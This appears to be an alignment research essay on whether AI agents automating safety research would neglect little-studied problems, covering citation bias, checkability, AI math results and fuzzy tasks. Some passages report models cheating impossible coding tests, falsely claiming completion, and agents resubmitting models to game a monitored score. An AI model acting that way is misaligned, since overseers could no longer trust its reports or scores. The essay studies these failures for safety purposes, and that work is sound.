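Of this research's findings, the one about data applies best to alignment. Scientists adopted AI most in topics where it had data to work with, and those who used it did better in their careers. This supports the claim that effort goes where AI is most capable, at least when people decide where to use the tools and get credit for measurable results. A laboratory that assigns agents to problems is in much the same position. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks for practical reasons, as a biologist might choose a protein with plenty of data.

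But alignment researchers are rarely short of raw data, because they can generate as many conversations with a model as they can afford. To study latent knowledge, they lack reliable labels for what the model knew in each conversation. If AI-assisted research favours topics with usable data, we should expect it to favour jailbreaks over latent knowledge, even if there were thousands of papers on latent knowledge.

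The size of the effect may not transfer either. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers were a small addition to a literature that people mostly produced without AI. If agents come to do most alignment research, there will be far less human work to offset their preferences, so a modest bias could do more damage. On the other hand, agents don't need promotions or grants, so a manager can assign them an unpopular problem without harming anyone's career.

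James Evans, a co-author of Hao and colleagues' study, told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that agents will have the same problem as people using AI tools, a "collective benchmarking fate", unless developers build in curiosity and disagreement. He also said that AI "does not have to go there", and that funders could support both new data collection and work that AI can't yet easily optimise. His forecast is plausible, but the study behind it is about scientists' choices, not agents'.

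The survey by Bao and colleagues is closer to the question because language models came up with the ideas. The researchers took the central puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, asked 26 models to propose hypotheses, and had 6,749 of the preprints' authors rate the hypotheses. Models that answer without first reasoning at length proposed very similar ideas, while reasoning models, which research agents now use, explored a wider range. Evidence that older chat models produce a narrow range of ideas may therefore not apply to current agents.

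Scientists rated the AI-generated ideas for social science as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than those for any other field. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where interpretations compete, because there is no consensus to imitate. If so, models could also do worse on pre-paradigmatic alignment problems, even those with a large literature. But the scientists rated no human ideas for comparison, so social scientists may just be harsher judges. The study also didn't test which puzzles the models would rate as worth solving, because a person had already chosen the puzzle.

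## Does AI assistance concentrate citations on well-known work?

When a language model lists references from memory, it strongly favours famous papers. But when scientists start writing with a model's help, the papers they cite become slightly less famous on average. An automated research agent that favours famous papers when it surveys a field before choosing a question could miss problems that only little-known papers discuss.

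Well-known work tends to attract still more attention, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Human authors produced this effect long before language models existed, so the studies below compare models with people rather than with an ideal of evenly distributed attention.

### What models cite from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, studied 166 machine learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff. They removed the reference details from each introduction and asked GPT-4 to suggest a work for each missing reference. About 64% of the suggested works existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references. The preference for highly cited work remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length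 and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same preference.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment covering the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper really had. About 117,000 of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real work. Around 90% of those works were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the rate for the papers' actual references.

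GPT-4o's suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's subject as the paper's actual references. But it often suggested the same works for different papers, and only 9% of the suggested works that exist appeared in the reference list of the paper they were suggested for.

Some of this preference could come from how the researchers checked the suggestions. If a model garbles the details of obscure papers, those suggestions fail the check and only the famous papers remain. In the first experiment, GPT-4 did invent references most often where the authors had cited little-known work. In the second, the researchers compared the suggestions that passed the check with an equal number of each paper's most-cited references. The suggestions still had more citations, so faulty recall of obscure papers can't explain the whole difference.

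### Why famous papers are easier to remember

Models recall facts better when more documents mention them, as Kandpal and colleagues found with trivia questions. A famous paper appears in the reference lists of thousands of other papers. Outsiders can't count how often a paper occurs in a commercial model's training data, so researchers use the paper's citation count as a stand-in.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. The more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's bibliographic record matched the real one (a correlation of 0.75, with citations on a logarithmic scale). Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the record almost word for word. The sample is small, and the correlation leaves out 19 records that the model invented completely.

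Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, first tested whether the stand-in works. They searched two open collections of training text for about 6,000 papers and found that those with fewer than five citations hardly appeared, while those with more than 128 appeared much more often. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written each of 9,108 papers in eight fields. Their error rate counts both invented and missing names:

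error rate = (invented + missing) / (correct + invented + missing)

The error rate for naming a paper's authors was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. This rate is the number of missing and wrong names divided by the total number of correct, missing and wrong names. If a paper has three authors and a model names two of them plus someone who isn't an author, the rate is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

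A multiple-choice version of the test indicated that the models had mostly stored the names but could not recall them without a cue. This is encouraging for research agents, since a search result or a colleague's hint might be enough to help them recall an obscure paper.

### When models disagree with the papers they cite

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference depends on why someone is citing a paper. The researchers took 1,746 papers from 2025 language-processing conferences, deleted each sentence that cited other work, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended.

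The models' references had up to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' references. The gap was widest for references that supported the paper's argument. It was much smaller for references used as a contrast, such as a rival method or a conflicting result, and two models chose less-cited work than people did in those cases. But the models' choices in those cases were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's.

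Models also used a smaller share of their citations to contrast their work with someone else's, 11% to 17% compared with 19% for people. This may affect the choice of problems more than a bias toward well-known papers does, because researchers often find open questions where published results conflict. A survey of methods for reading a model's beliefs would be much less useful if it cited every method approvingly and left out the cases where the methods fail.

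However, the models largely avoided the human habit of citing a paper's own authors or their direct collaborators, which narrows attention. People did this 7% to 10% of the time, while no model did it more than 1.6% of the time.

### What changes when models can search

Current research agents search the web, so they can cite papers they don't remember. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that reads a whole paper and then follows the references in the works it finds. The system found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as an ordinary keyword search. Following references probably works less well for finding papers that hardly anyone has cited.

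The same study casts doubt on human reference lists as a standard. A language model judged only 51% of the works people had cited to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated rankings. A model that departs from an author's list may therefore sometimes be improving on it.

Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-5.1 searching the web as it wrote. Search made almost no difference to tone. With or without it, about 10% of the model's citations expressed a contrast, while people had done so in a third of the selected passages. The researchers conclude that the differences between models and people arise during writing, not from poor access to papers. Their test supports this for tone, but they didn't report whether search changed how famous the cited papers were.

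Even after a perfect search, a model must decide which results to use. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang et al., 2026) studied that decision separately from search. The researchers collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They gave each of eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 papers and had it write short articles citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, reassigned the years and hid the citation counts.

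The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations. If the models had chosen at random, the top twelve would have received 15.6%, because some papers would be picked more often than others by chance. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. But one expert did most of that work, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

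The models also tended to favour the same papers. Even the best mixture of models had 55% of the average model's excess concentration, so a laboratory couldn't remove most of it by using agents from several companies.

But these weren't necessarily the most famous papers. All 120 had between 50 and 500 citations, and the models preferred work on core methods and theory to applied work. If that preference carried over to alignment, it might even help agent foundations. The models' preferences also mattered only because they were limited to ten papers. Without that limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism.

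Alemohammad and colleagues then added eight of the models' own articles to the collection for eleven further rounds. By the end, the models cited a human-written paper 63% of the time they saw one, up from 33%, but such papers had become so rare that they received only 15.6% of all citations. If agents write most of a literature, each agent that finds a human paper could therefore be more likely to cite it, even as human work as a whole receives a smaller share of citations.

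### What people cite when they use models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied scientists' actual behaviour by analysing 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three archives that cover the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, social sciences and humanities.

To detect AI use, they compared the wording of abstracts from before 2023 with that of versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They assumed an author had adopted AI when a later abstract first resembled the rewritten ones, then compared that author with similar scientists who showed no sign of using a model. After adoption, scientists posted 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on the archive and the author's background. The largest increases were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who may have gained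 most from help with writing in English.

To study reading, the researchers compared the preprints that people opened from Bing before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to the search engine in February 2023, using Google users as a control. To study citations, they compared adopters with non-adopters across 101.6 million references.

| | Opened through Bing after the chatbot's release | Cited by scientists after adopting a model |
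|---|---|---|
| Books | 26.3% more | 11.9% more likely |
| Age of the work | About 2 months newer | About 4.5 months newer |
| Existing citations | Fewer | 2.34% lower citation impact |

So neither group moved toward famous work. The 2.34% difference is small, and the shift toward recent work may explain some or all of it, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The safest reading is that adopters' references did not become more famous.

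The study also measures AI use indirectly, through scientists' writing. It would count someone who used a model only to polish an abstract and found every reference by hand, but miss someone who found papers with a chatbot and wrote without one. Scientists may also have started using AI when they began a new project with a different literature, which could itself change what they cited. The study excluded core AI subfields, which probably removed most alignment research, and its data end before tools that conduct long literature searches became common.

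Feng and colleagues' study of health informatics supports a similar conclusion. Papers written with AI help had longer and more varied reference lists. But the researchers warn that easier searching can also lead writers to cite works with little connection to their argument.

### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index

A reference list can also be narrow because it draws on few fields. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, measured this in about two million biomedical and life science articles from 2021 to 2024, using the Herfindahl index:

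HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of a paper's references that come from field i. Suppose an alignment paper has 20 references, of which ten are from computer science, six from mathematics and four from philosophy. Its index is

HHI = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

The index would be 1 if all 20 references came from computer science, and about 0.04 if references were spread evenly over the 26 fields in the study.

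Yan and Ni estimated how much of each paper's text looked AI-written and compared papers by the same author in the same field. Papers with more AI-like text cited a wider range of fields, but the difference was much smaller in 2024 than in 2021. The coefficient relating AI-like text to the concentration of a paper's references went from −0.561 to −0.207. Taken at face value, ten percentage points more AI-like text went with a concentration index about 0.06 lower in 2021 and 0.02 lower in 2024.

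The coefficient could have changed because the detector's score came to measure something different, even if nobody changed how they chose references. Few scientists had a capable language model in 2021, so the detector was probably responding to a standardised style of writing. Once many scientists used ChatGPT, the score also began to reflect actual AI use. The change is therefore not evidence that language models made reference lists narrower.

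The index also doesn't measure fame. A paper that cited the most famous work in each of the 26 fields would get the lowest possible score. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated the index over individual papers instead of fields. With 120 papers, the minimum is 1/120, or 0.0083. Their models scored between 0.0120 and 0.0157, compared with 0.0091 for random choices.

### Why both findings can be right

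After adopting AI models, authors did not cite far better-known work than before, as they would have if they had pasted in whatever references the models recalled. They were therefore either finding references another way or selecting carefully from the models' suggestions.

A model that suggests mostly famous papers could still broaden the citations of scientists who know their field, because only papers they weren't already planning to cite would change their lists. Suppose a scientist plans to cite the nine best-known papers on a subject, and a model suggests those nine and an obscure one. The suggestions are 90% famous, but the scientist's list gains only the obscure paper.

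Search can produce the same result. The chatbot in Bing retrieved pages instead of relying only on memory, and it could point readers to a relevant passage deep inside a book. Algaba and colleagues excluded search to measure what the model had absorbed in training.

An automated researcher falls between these cases. It can search, as Chen and colleagues' librarian agents did, but an expert who already knows the famous papers may not review its choices. If it relies mostly on memory, the findings on recall are the better guide. If it searches widely, how it selects from the search results matters more, but the evidence on selection comes from one narrow subject.

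Hao and colleagues found that citations to papers that use AI as a research method are unusually concentrated. They did not measure which works people cite when a language model helps them write, so their finding does not answer this section's question.

### From citations to neglected problems

None of these studies measured whether skewed references change which problems anyone works on. Algaba and colleagues leave the effects on scientific discovery to future research, and the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' study chose papers to cite on an assigned subject. To test this, researchers could give some agents a survey dominated by famous alignment papers and others a more balanced one, then ask each agent to divide a research budget among problems of its choice.

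The skewed survey might lead an agent to neglect problems with little literature. An agent that reads forty papers on jailbreaks and one on latent knowledge may not learn enough about latent knowledge to propose a good experiment. It might also take the number of papers as a sign of importance. But an agent could instead choose a problem because little has been written about it, particularly if it has been told to do original work, since a gap in a survey is an obvious place to look for something new.

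A neglected problem can also be well known. The 2021 proposal on eliciting latent knowledge is well known among alignment researchers, even though few results have followed. An agent that surveyed only well-known work could still find that problem. It would be more likely to miss work such as Byrnes's on brain-like AI, which he has developed largely alone.

Citing obscure work also doesn't mean working on an obscure problem. A paper on jailbreaks could cite thirty little-known papers on jailbreaks, or get a low Herfindahl index by drawing on linguistics and psychology, and still add to one of the most crowded topics in alignment. The newer and less-cited references that Kusumegi and colleagues found could come from papers like these. They could also come from scientists who had moved to less popular questions and had only little-known work to cite. In that case, the change of problem would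 have caused the change in references.

This evidence is also difficult to apply to alignment because Algaba and colleagues checked suggested references against databases of scholarly publications, and much of the work on sparsely studied alignment problems appears only on forums. If a model had correctly recalled a forum post about latent knowledge, they would probably have counted it as an invented reference.

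## Is the obstacle missing literature or the lack of a way to check answers?

The lack of a way to check answers is probably the bigger obstacle. AI systems have solved mathematical problems on which people had written very little, and a proof checker works as well on an obscure question as on a famous one. In alignment, the two obstacles are hard to tell apart because they tend to occur together. Reducing jailbreaks has many papers and good benchmarks, while eliciting latent knowledge has few papers and no accepted test. To measure the effect of each obstacle, we need problems that have only one of them.

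| | Much literature | Little literature |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap check** | Alignment: reducing jailbreaks. Mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers | Alignment: the natural latents conjecture. Mathematics: the lesser-known questions of Paul Erdős, who posed thousands |
| **No cheap check** | Alignment: deciding what values a model should have. Philosophy: what makes an action right | Alignment: eliciting latent knowledge. Politics: how to govern a settlement on Mars |

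If missing literature is the main obstacle, agents should do well on the left column and badly on the right, whether or not a check exists. If missing checks are the main obstacle, agents should do well on the top row and badly on the bottom, however much people have written. Both explanations predict success on jailbreaks and the Riemann hypothesis, and failure on latent knowledge and Mars. Their predictions differ for natural latents and Erdős's lesser-known questions, where an agent has a check but little to read, and for values and ethics, where it has plenty to read but no check.

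The proof of the natural latents conjecture supports the view that the obstacle is the lack of a way to check answers. So does the success of Wen and colleagues' agents on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem with little prior literature but a clear score. There are many more such cases in mathematics.

### Hundreds of open problems at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open math problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made at least partial progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT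 Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof checker that Lorell used for natural latents.

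Counterexamples are often the easiest answers to check, because a single case can refute a general statement. If AI systems could solve only problems whose answers are extremely easy to check, we might expect most of the results to be counterexamples, but only 78 of the 372 were.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must judge whether the statement captures the question mathematicians had in mind. In a mature field, this often takes little work. For example, one of the model's results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a formal statement that is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

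But being able to check answers can't be the whole explanation. A proof for any of the 4,000 problems could in principle have been checked, yet OpenAI reported no progress on about 3,600 of them. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects similar cases, where a program can verify an answer but nobody knew one when Epoch set the problem. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their places. A computer could check a proposed grid almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids, so someone needs a good idea of where to look.

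### Does success rise with attention?

If literature helps, AI systems should solve a larger share of much-discussed problems than of equally hard but obscure ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models. AI can therefore succeed on a problem with an enormous literature, but we need success rates for both famous and obscure problems to judge whether the literature helped.

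OpenAI's release allows a rough comparison. According to Leech and colleagues, the results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. Suppose the model attempted n of those 500. Its success rates were then

top-ranked problems: 90 / n ≥ 90 / 500 = 18%

all other problems: (372 − 90) / (4,000 − n) ≤ 282 / 3,500 ≈ 8%

However many of the top 500 problems the model attempted, it succeeded at least twice as often on those as on the rest. This favours missing literature as the obstacle, especially if the top-ranked problems are harder.

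But a highly ranked problem may not have a large literature, and the gap may have other causes. OpenAI may have used more computing on famous problems. It says the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that the model used far more than three hours of computing. Mathematicians have also had more time to state famous problems precisely. If researchers had a list of the roughly 3,600 failures, they could count the papers on every problem and compare problems of similar difficulty.

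Older lists of open problems are less useful here. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers how fast people solve problems from lists such as Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, but calls this a crude measure. Problems get on such lists because someone thought they were important, so we can learn little from them about neglected problems.

### Little-studied Erdős problems

Erdős's questions are a better test because they range from famous conjectures to curiosities that hardly anyone remembered. They were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Bloom wondered whether modern methods could resolve the more obscure ones.

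From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", mostly before AI systems could contribute much. In some cases the site's users had found or verified an old proof. Some of these problems had evidently stayed on the list because nobody had looked at them closely.

AI systems have since solved some problems that people had not. In January 2026, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

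But some apparent successes turned out to be rediscoveries. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto had posted what he and Price believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Another team led by DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open, and the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A problem can therefore seem to have no literature even though its answer is already in print.

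Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who worked on many Erdős problems with the site's users, raised this difficulty in a 2026 lecture. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes his view that a problem can be "contaminated" by earlier literature to different degrees. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution it saw in training. At the other, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. Tao also complained that AI developers announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

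Adamczewski and Bloom tried to fix the second problem by choosing 68 open Erdős problems in advance and giving five AI models $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October. Bloom had picked the problems because they were interesting and difficult, so the results are better evidence about hard problems than about neglected ones.

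The success rates in these studies aren't comparable, because the models, budgets and problems were all different. The studies do show that a small literature doesn't prevent an AI system from solving a problem when it can check its work. They don't show that literature is unhelpful, because obscure problems may be easier on average than famous ones that many people have tried and failed to solve. Some obscure problems may be unsolved only because nobody has tried them.

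The Erdős problems also illustrate how being able to check answers attracts effort. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that once Bloom had put the problems in one place, laboratories realised the collection "could effectively be a benchmark". DeepMind's May experiment included only problems already written in formal logic, so its agent did not attempt the others, however many papers discussed them.

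### A thin literature in a mature field

Even an Erdős problem that nobody has written about is a problem in number theory, combinatorics or graph theory. A model working on it can use that field's definitions, methods and standards of proof, and a great many papers discuss methods that might solve the problem.

Several recent results relied on such methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. The trick, along with two papers that used it, appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". In May, another OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory to refute Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points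 in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had successfully applied that distant field to the problem before.

The zeta result also used existing work. It proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrow region that shrinks as the imaginary part grows. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

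A model can also depart from the approach earlier researchers favoured. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether any algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that people had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula. OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition.

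So a sparsely studied problem in a mature field is not much like a pre-paradigmatic one, because researchers in the mature field have already mostly decided what an answer would look like. When Erdős had stated a question ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version, and other mathematicians could generally recognise it as sensible. Anyone doing the same for latent knowledge would have to decide what it means for a model to "know" something, and alignment researchers might reject the result.

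Wentworth and Lorell had already stated the natural latents conjecture in terms of information theory, which makes it much closer to an Erdős problem. Results in mathematics are therefore good evidence about the parts of agent foundations that people have turned into precise conjectures, but weak evidence about finding the right conjecture.

Quanta reports that language models have done better in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory than in other areas of mathematics. Proofs can be checked in all of these areas, so the difference must have another cause, such as how much background a problem needs or how much of the field's work the model has learned. The difference may be shrinking, since OpenAI's October results cover most broad areas of mathematics.

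### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Most alignment problems are not theorems. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they borrow from Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

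A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. A model trained on those judgements will learn the same mistakes. Training also rewards whatever reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

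Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. Someone who wants a model to be better at coding can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely run the equivalent test on a powerful model, so they have to judge how much they can infer about it from indirect evidence. That judgment is fuzzy, and so is combining correlated evidence into an overall safety assessment.

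Even tasks that look easy to score can depend on judgement calls. An agent searching for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret the response. A benchmark can score the result without showing whether those decisions were sensible.

An enormous amount has been written about programming, but that doesn't make an agent's reports about its own coding trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Outsiders could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. A false report of having extracted a model's latent knowledge would be much harder to catch.

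The history of physics also suggests that a literature is less useful when nobody has tested its claims well. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, despite lacking evidence for it. They lost confidence in it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A language model trained on physics papers from the 1870s would probably have reproduced this error, and training it on more such papers would not have helped. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing corrects such errors well in physics but less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

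### Three kinds of research, by how people judge them

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people try to improve an agreed measurement, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with jailbreaks. In "normal science", people run experiments and interpret the results, as they do in biology and in much research on how language models behave. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to judge the arguments directly. Deciding what "alignment" should mean is largely conceptual.

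The categories don't depend on how much conceptual thinking the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because people could test it with mathematics and experiments.

Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of evaluating ideas in ordinary science and a worse one in philosophy, even though philosophy has one of the oldest literatures. If people can't reliably tell good philosophy from bad, giving an agent more of it to read won't necessarily improve the agent's arguments. This is the best argument for the checking explanation in the lower-left corner of the table, where problems have plenty of literature but answers are hard to check.

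There is little direct evidence on how AI systems perform in fields that have a large literature but no easy way to check answers. AI-generated social science hypotheses received low ratings in Bao and colleagues' survey. This fits the explanation that the obstacle is the lack of a way to check answers, but only weakly, because the survey had no human comparison.

### Do ordinary experiments need conceptual judgement too?

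A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science already relies heavily on conceptual work. While looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the commenter found conflicting figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds.

The commenter imagined a scientist who refuses to do any conceptual thinking and trusts only tests. This scientist would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers again and conclude that biology is messy. According to the commenter, one measurement recorded how quickly the chemical left the gap between two nerve cells, on the hidden and incorrect assumption that this was how quickly the cells reabsorbed it. Repeating the measurements would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to suspect that the experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

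If this is right, training an agent on experimental feedback won't by itself make it a good scientist. The same applies to alignment experiments that seem to have clear results. A probe might appear to detect lies when it is detecting an unusual tone, and repeating the experiment on similar data would give the same high score.

Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate a claim, not the kind of thinking that produces it. An AI system might need conceptual insight to suggest that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it, but scientists could probably test the suggestion. He agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, and that companies will therefore have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. He expects that by the time AI can automate biology, it will also be able to automate the parts of alignment that resemble biology, provided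 it isn't deliberately holding back, but this still leaves the parts that resemble philosophy.

The commenter was not satisfied. When an AI system explains what a paper has overlooked, a person can usually verify the claim, but a person can't verify a claim that the paper has overlooked nothing. The commenter had already seen language models praise a flawed theory without mentioning its central confusion.

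Carlsmith answered that this problem isn't special to alignment, since a developer also can't tell whether a model has failed to suggest a better design for a neural network. That is a fair reply, because he was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research. But neglect would be harmful even if every field suffered from it equally. If an agent never mentions a line of research, there is no output to check, so even a good way to check its answers would not reveal the gap.

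Another commenter thought the three categories were a distraction and that the argument should compare progress that is easy to verify with progress that is hard to verify. Carlsmith accepted that this is what ultimately matters, but thought it important to explain what makes verification easy. Experiments and formal methods are among the most important factors he named.

### Failures without a benchmark

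Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against" on alignment failures that have no benchmark.

They suggest three ways around this. A model could learn from earlier generations of AI systems to forecast which new failures the next generation is likely to show, so that people know what to build tests for. Better statistical methods could estimate the risk of failures too rare to observe directly. A tool could turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the model would struggle to recognise as one.

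All three ideas are ways to create a check, and none requires a large research literature on the failure. The third could work from a handful of examples. If so, a failure nobody had written about could become a suitable target for automated research almost as soon as it was noticed. Someone would still have to notice it and judge whether the test measured the right thing.

How long a check takes also matters. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run was short. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. Agents researching these failures could still test their ideas, but they would get far fewer chances to learn from the results.

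Agents can also exploit a check. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted a model to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### What is left for literature to explain

The lack of a way to check answers explains most of the difference between jailbreaks and latent knowledge. If researchers published 1,000 new papers on latent knowledge but no way to tell whether a method works, agents would have more ideas to try but still couldn't choose between them. If a single paper introduced a reliable test, agents could start improving their scores immediately, as they did on weak-to-strong supervision.

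When answers to a problem can be checked, prior literature probably still helps. It supplies methods, and the higher success rate on top-ranked mathematical problems is what we would expect if more literature helps. But the most useful text is often about something other than the problem, as Sauer's papers were, so the number of papers on a problem is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. Even with a large literature and a clear score, AI may fail, as Epoch's agents did when they tried to invent a new training method.

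What people have written about a problem can also affect whether a model tries to solve it. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they misled it into thinking the problem was easier. Newer models may not have this weakness. If they do, an agent that reads that eliciting latent knowledge is famously hard might give up too soon, and more literature could make things worse.

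Literature may matter most for noticing what a check leaves out. An agent that had read about how neurotransmitters leave the gap between cells would be more likely to suspect that an experiment was measuring the wrong thing. An agent that had read many accounts of misleading honesty tests would have a better chance of recognising one. When a problem has no check at all, agents have little to rely on besides existing arguments, so the amount and quality of the literature could matter a great deal.

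## What would neglect do to plans to hand alignment research to AI?

Neglect could delay these plans if developers see that an important problem is unsolved and have to wait for a solution. If they don't notice the problem, they might deploy a dangerous system that they believe is safe. The two calculations below use made-up numbers to show what the length of the delay depends on.

### Illustrative calculation: a smaller share of much more work

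Suppose alignment researchers work 1,000 hours a week and spend 10% of them on little-studied problems. Agents then raise the total a hundredfold, while the share spent on those problems falls to 1%.

before: 1,000 × 10% = 100 hours

after: 100,000 × 1% = 1,000 hours

Work on sparsely studied problems rises tenfold. The amount of work on them would shrink only if their share fell below 0.1%. Something similar happened in agent foundations before AI agents did much research. Its share of safety papers fell sharply, but the number of papers on it rose slightly.

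The result depends on the hundredfold growth and on treating an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a person's. If agents are only a tenth as productive as people on problems without a score, their 1,000 hours accomplish as much as the original 100. The tenfold rise also doesn't help if the systems that need these solutions arrive more than ten times sooner.

The calculation also treats all sparsely studied problems as one group, so all 1,000 hours could go to weak-to-strong supervision, where progress can be scored, and none to eliciting latent knowledge.

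### Illustrative calculation: the slow part takes over

Suppose 100 researchers would need ten years, or 1,000 person-years, to do all the research that a safe system requires. Suppose also that agents make 80% of this work 20 times as fast, but the other 20%, on little-studied problems, only 1.5 times as fast.

well-studied problems: 800 / 20 = 40 person-years

sparsely studied problems: 200 / 1.5 ≈ 133 person-years

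The total falls to about 173 person-years, so the team finishes in 1.7 years and the whole project is 5.8 times as fast. Sparsely studied problems were a fifth of the original work but make up 77% of the new total.

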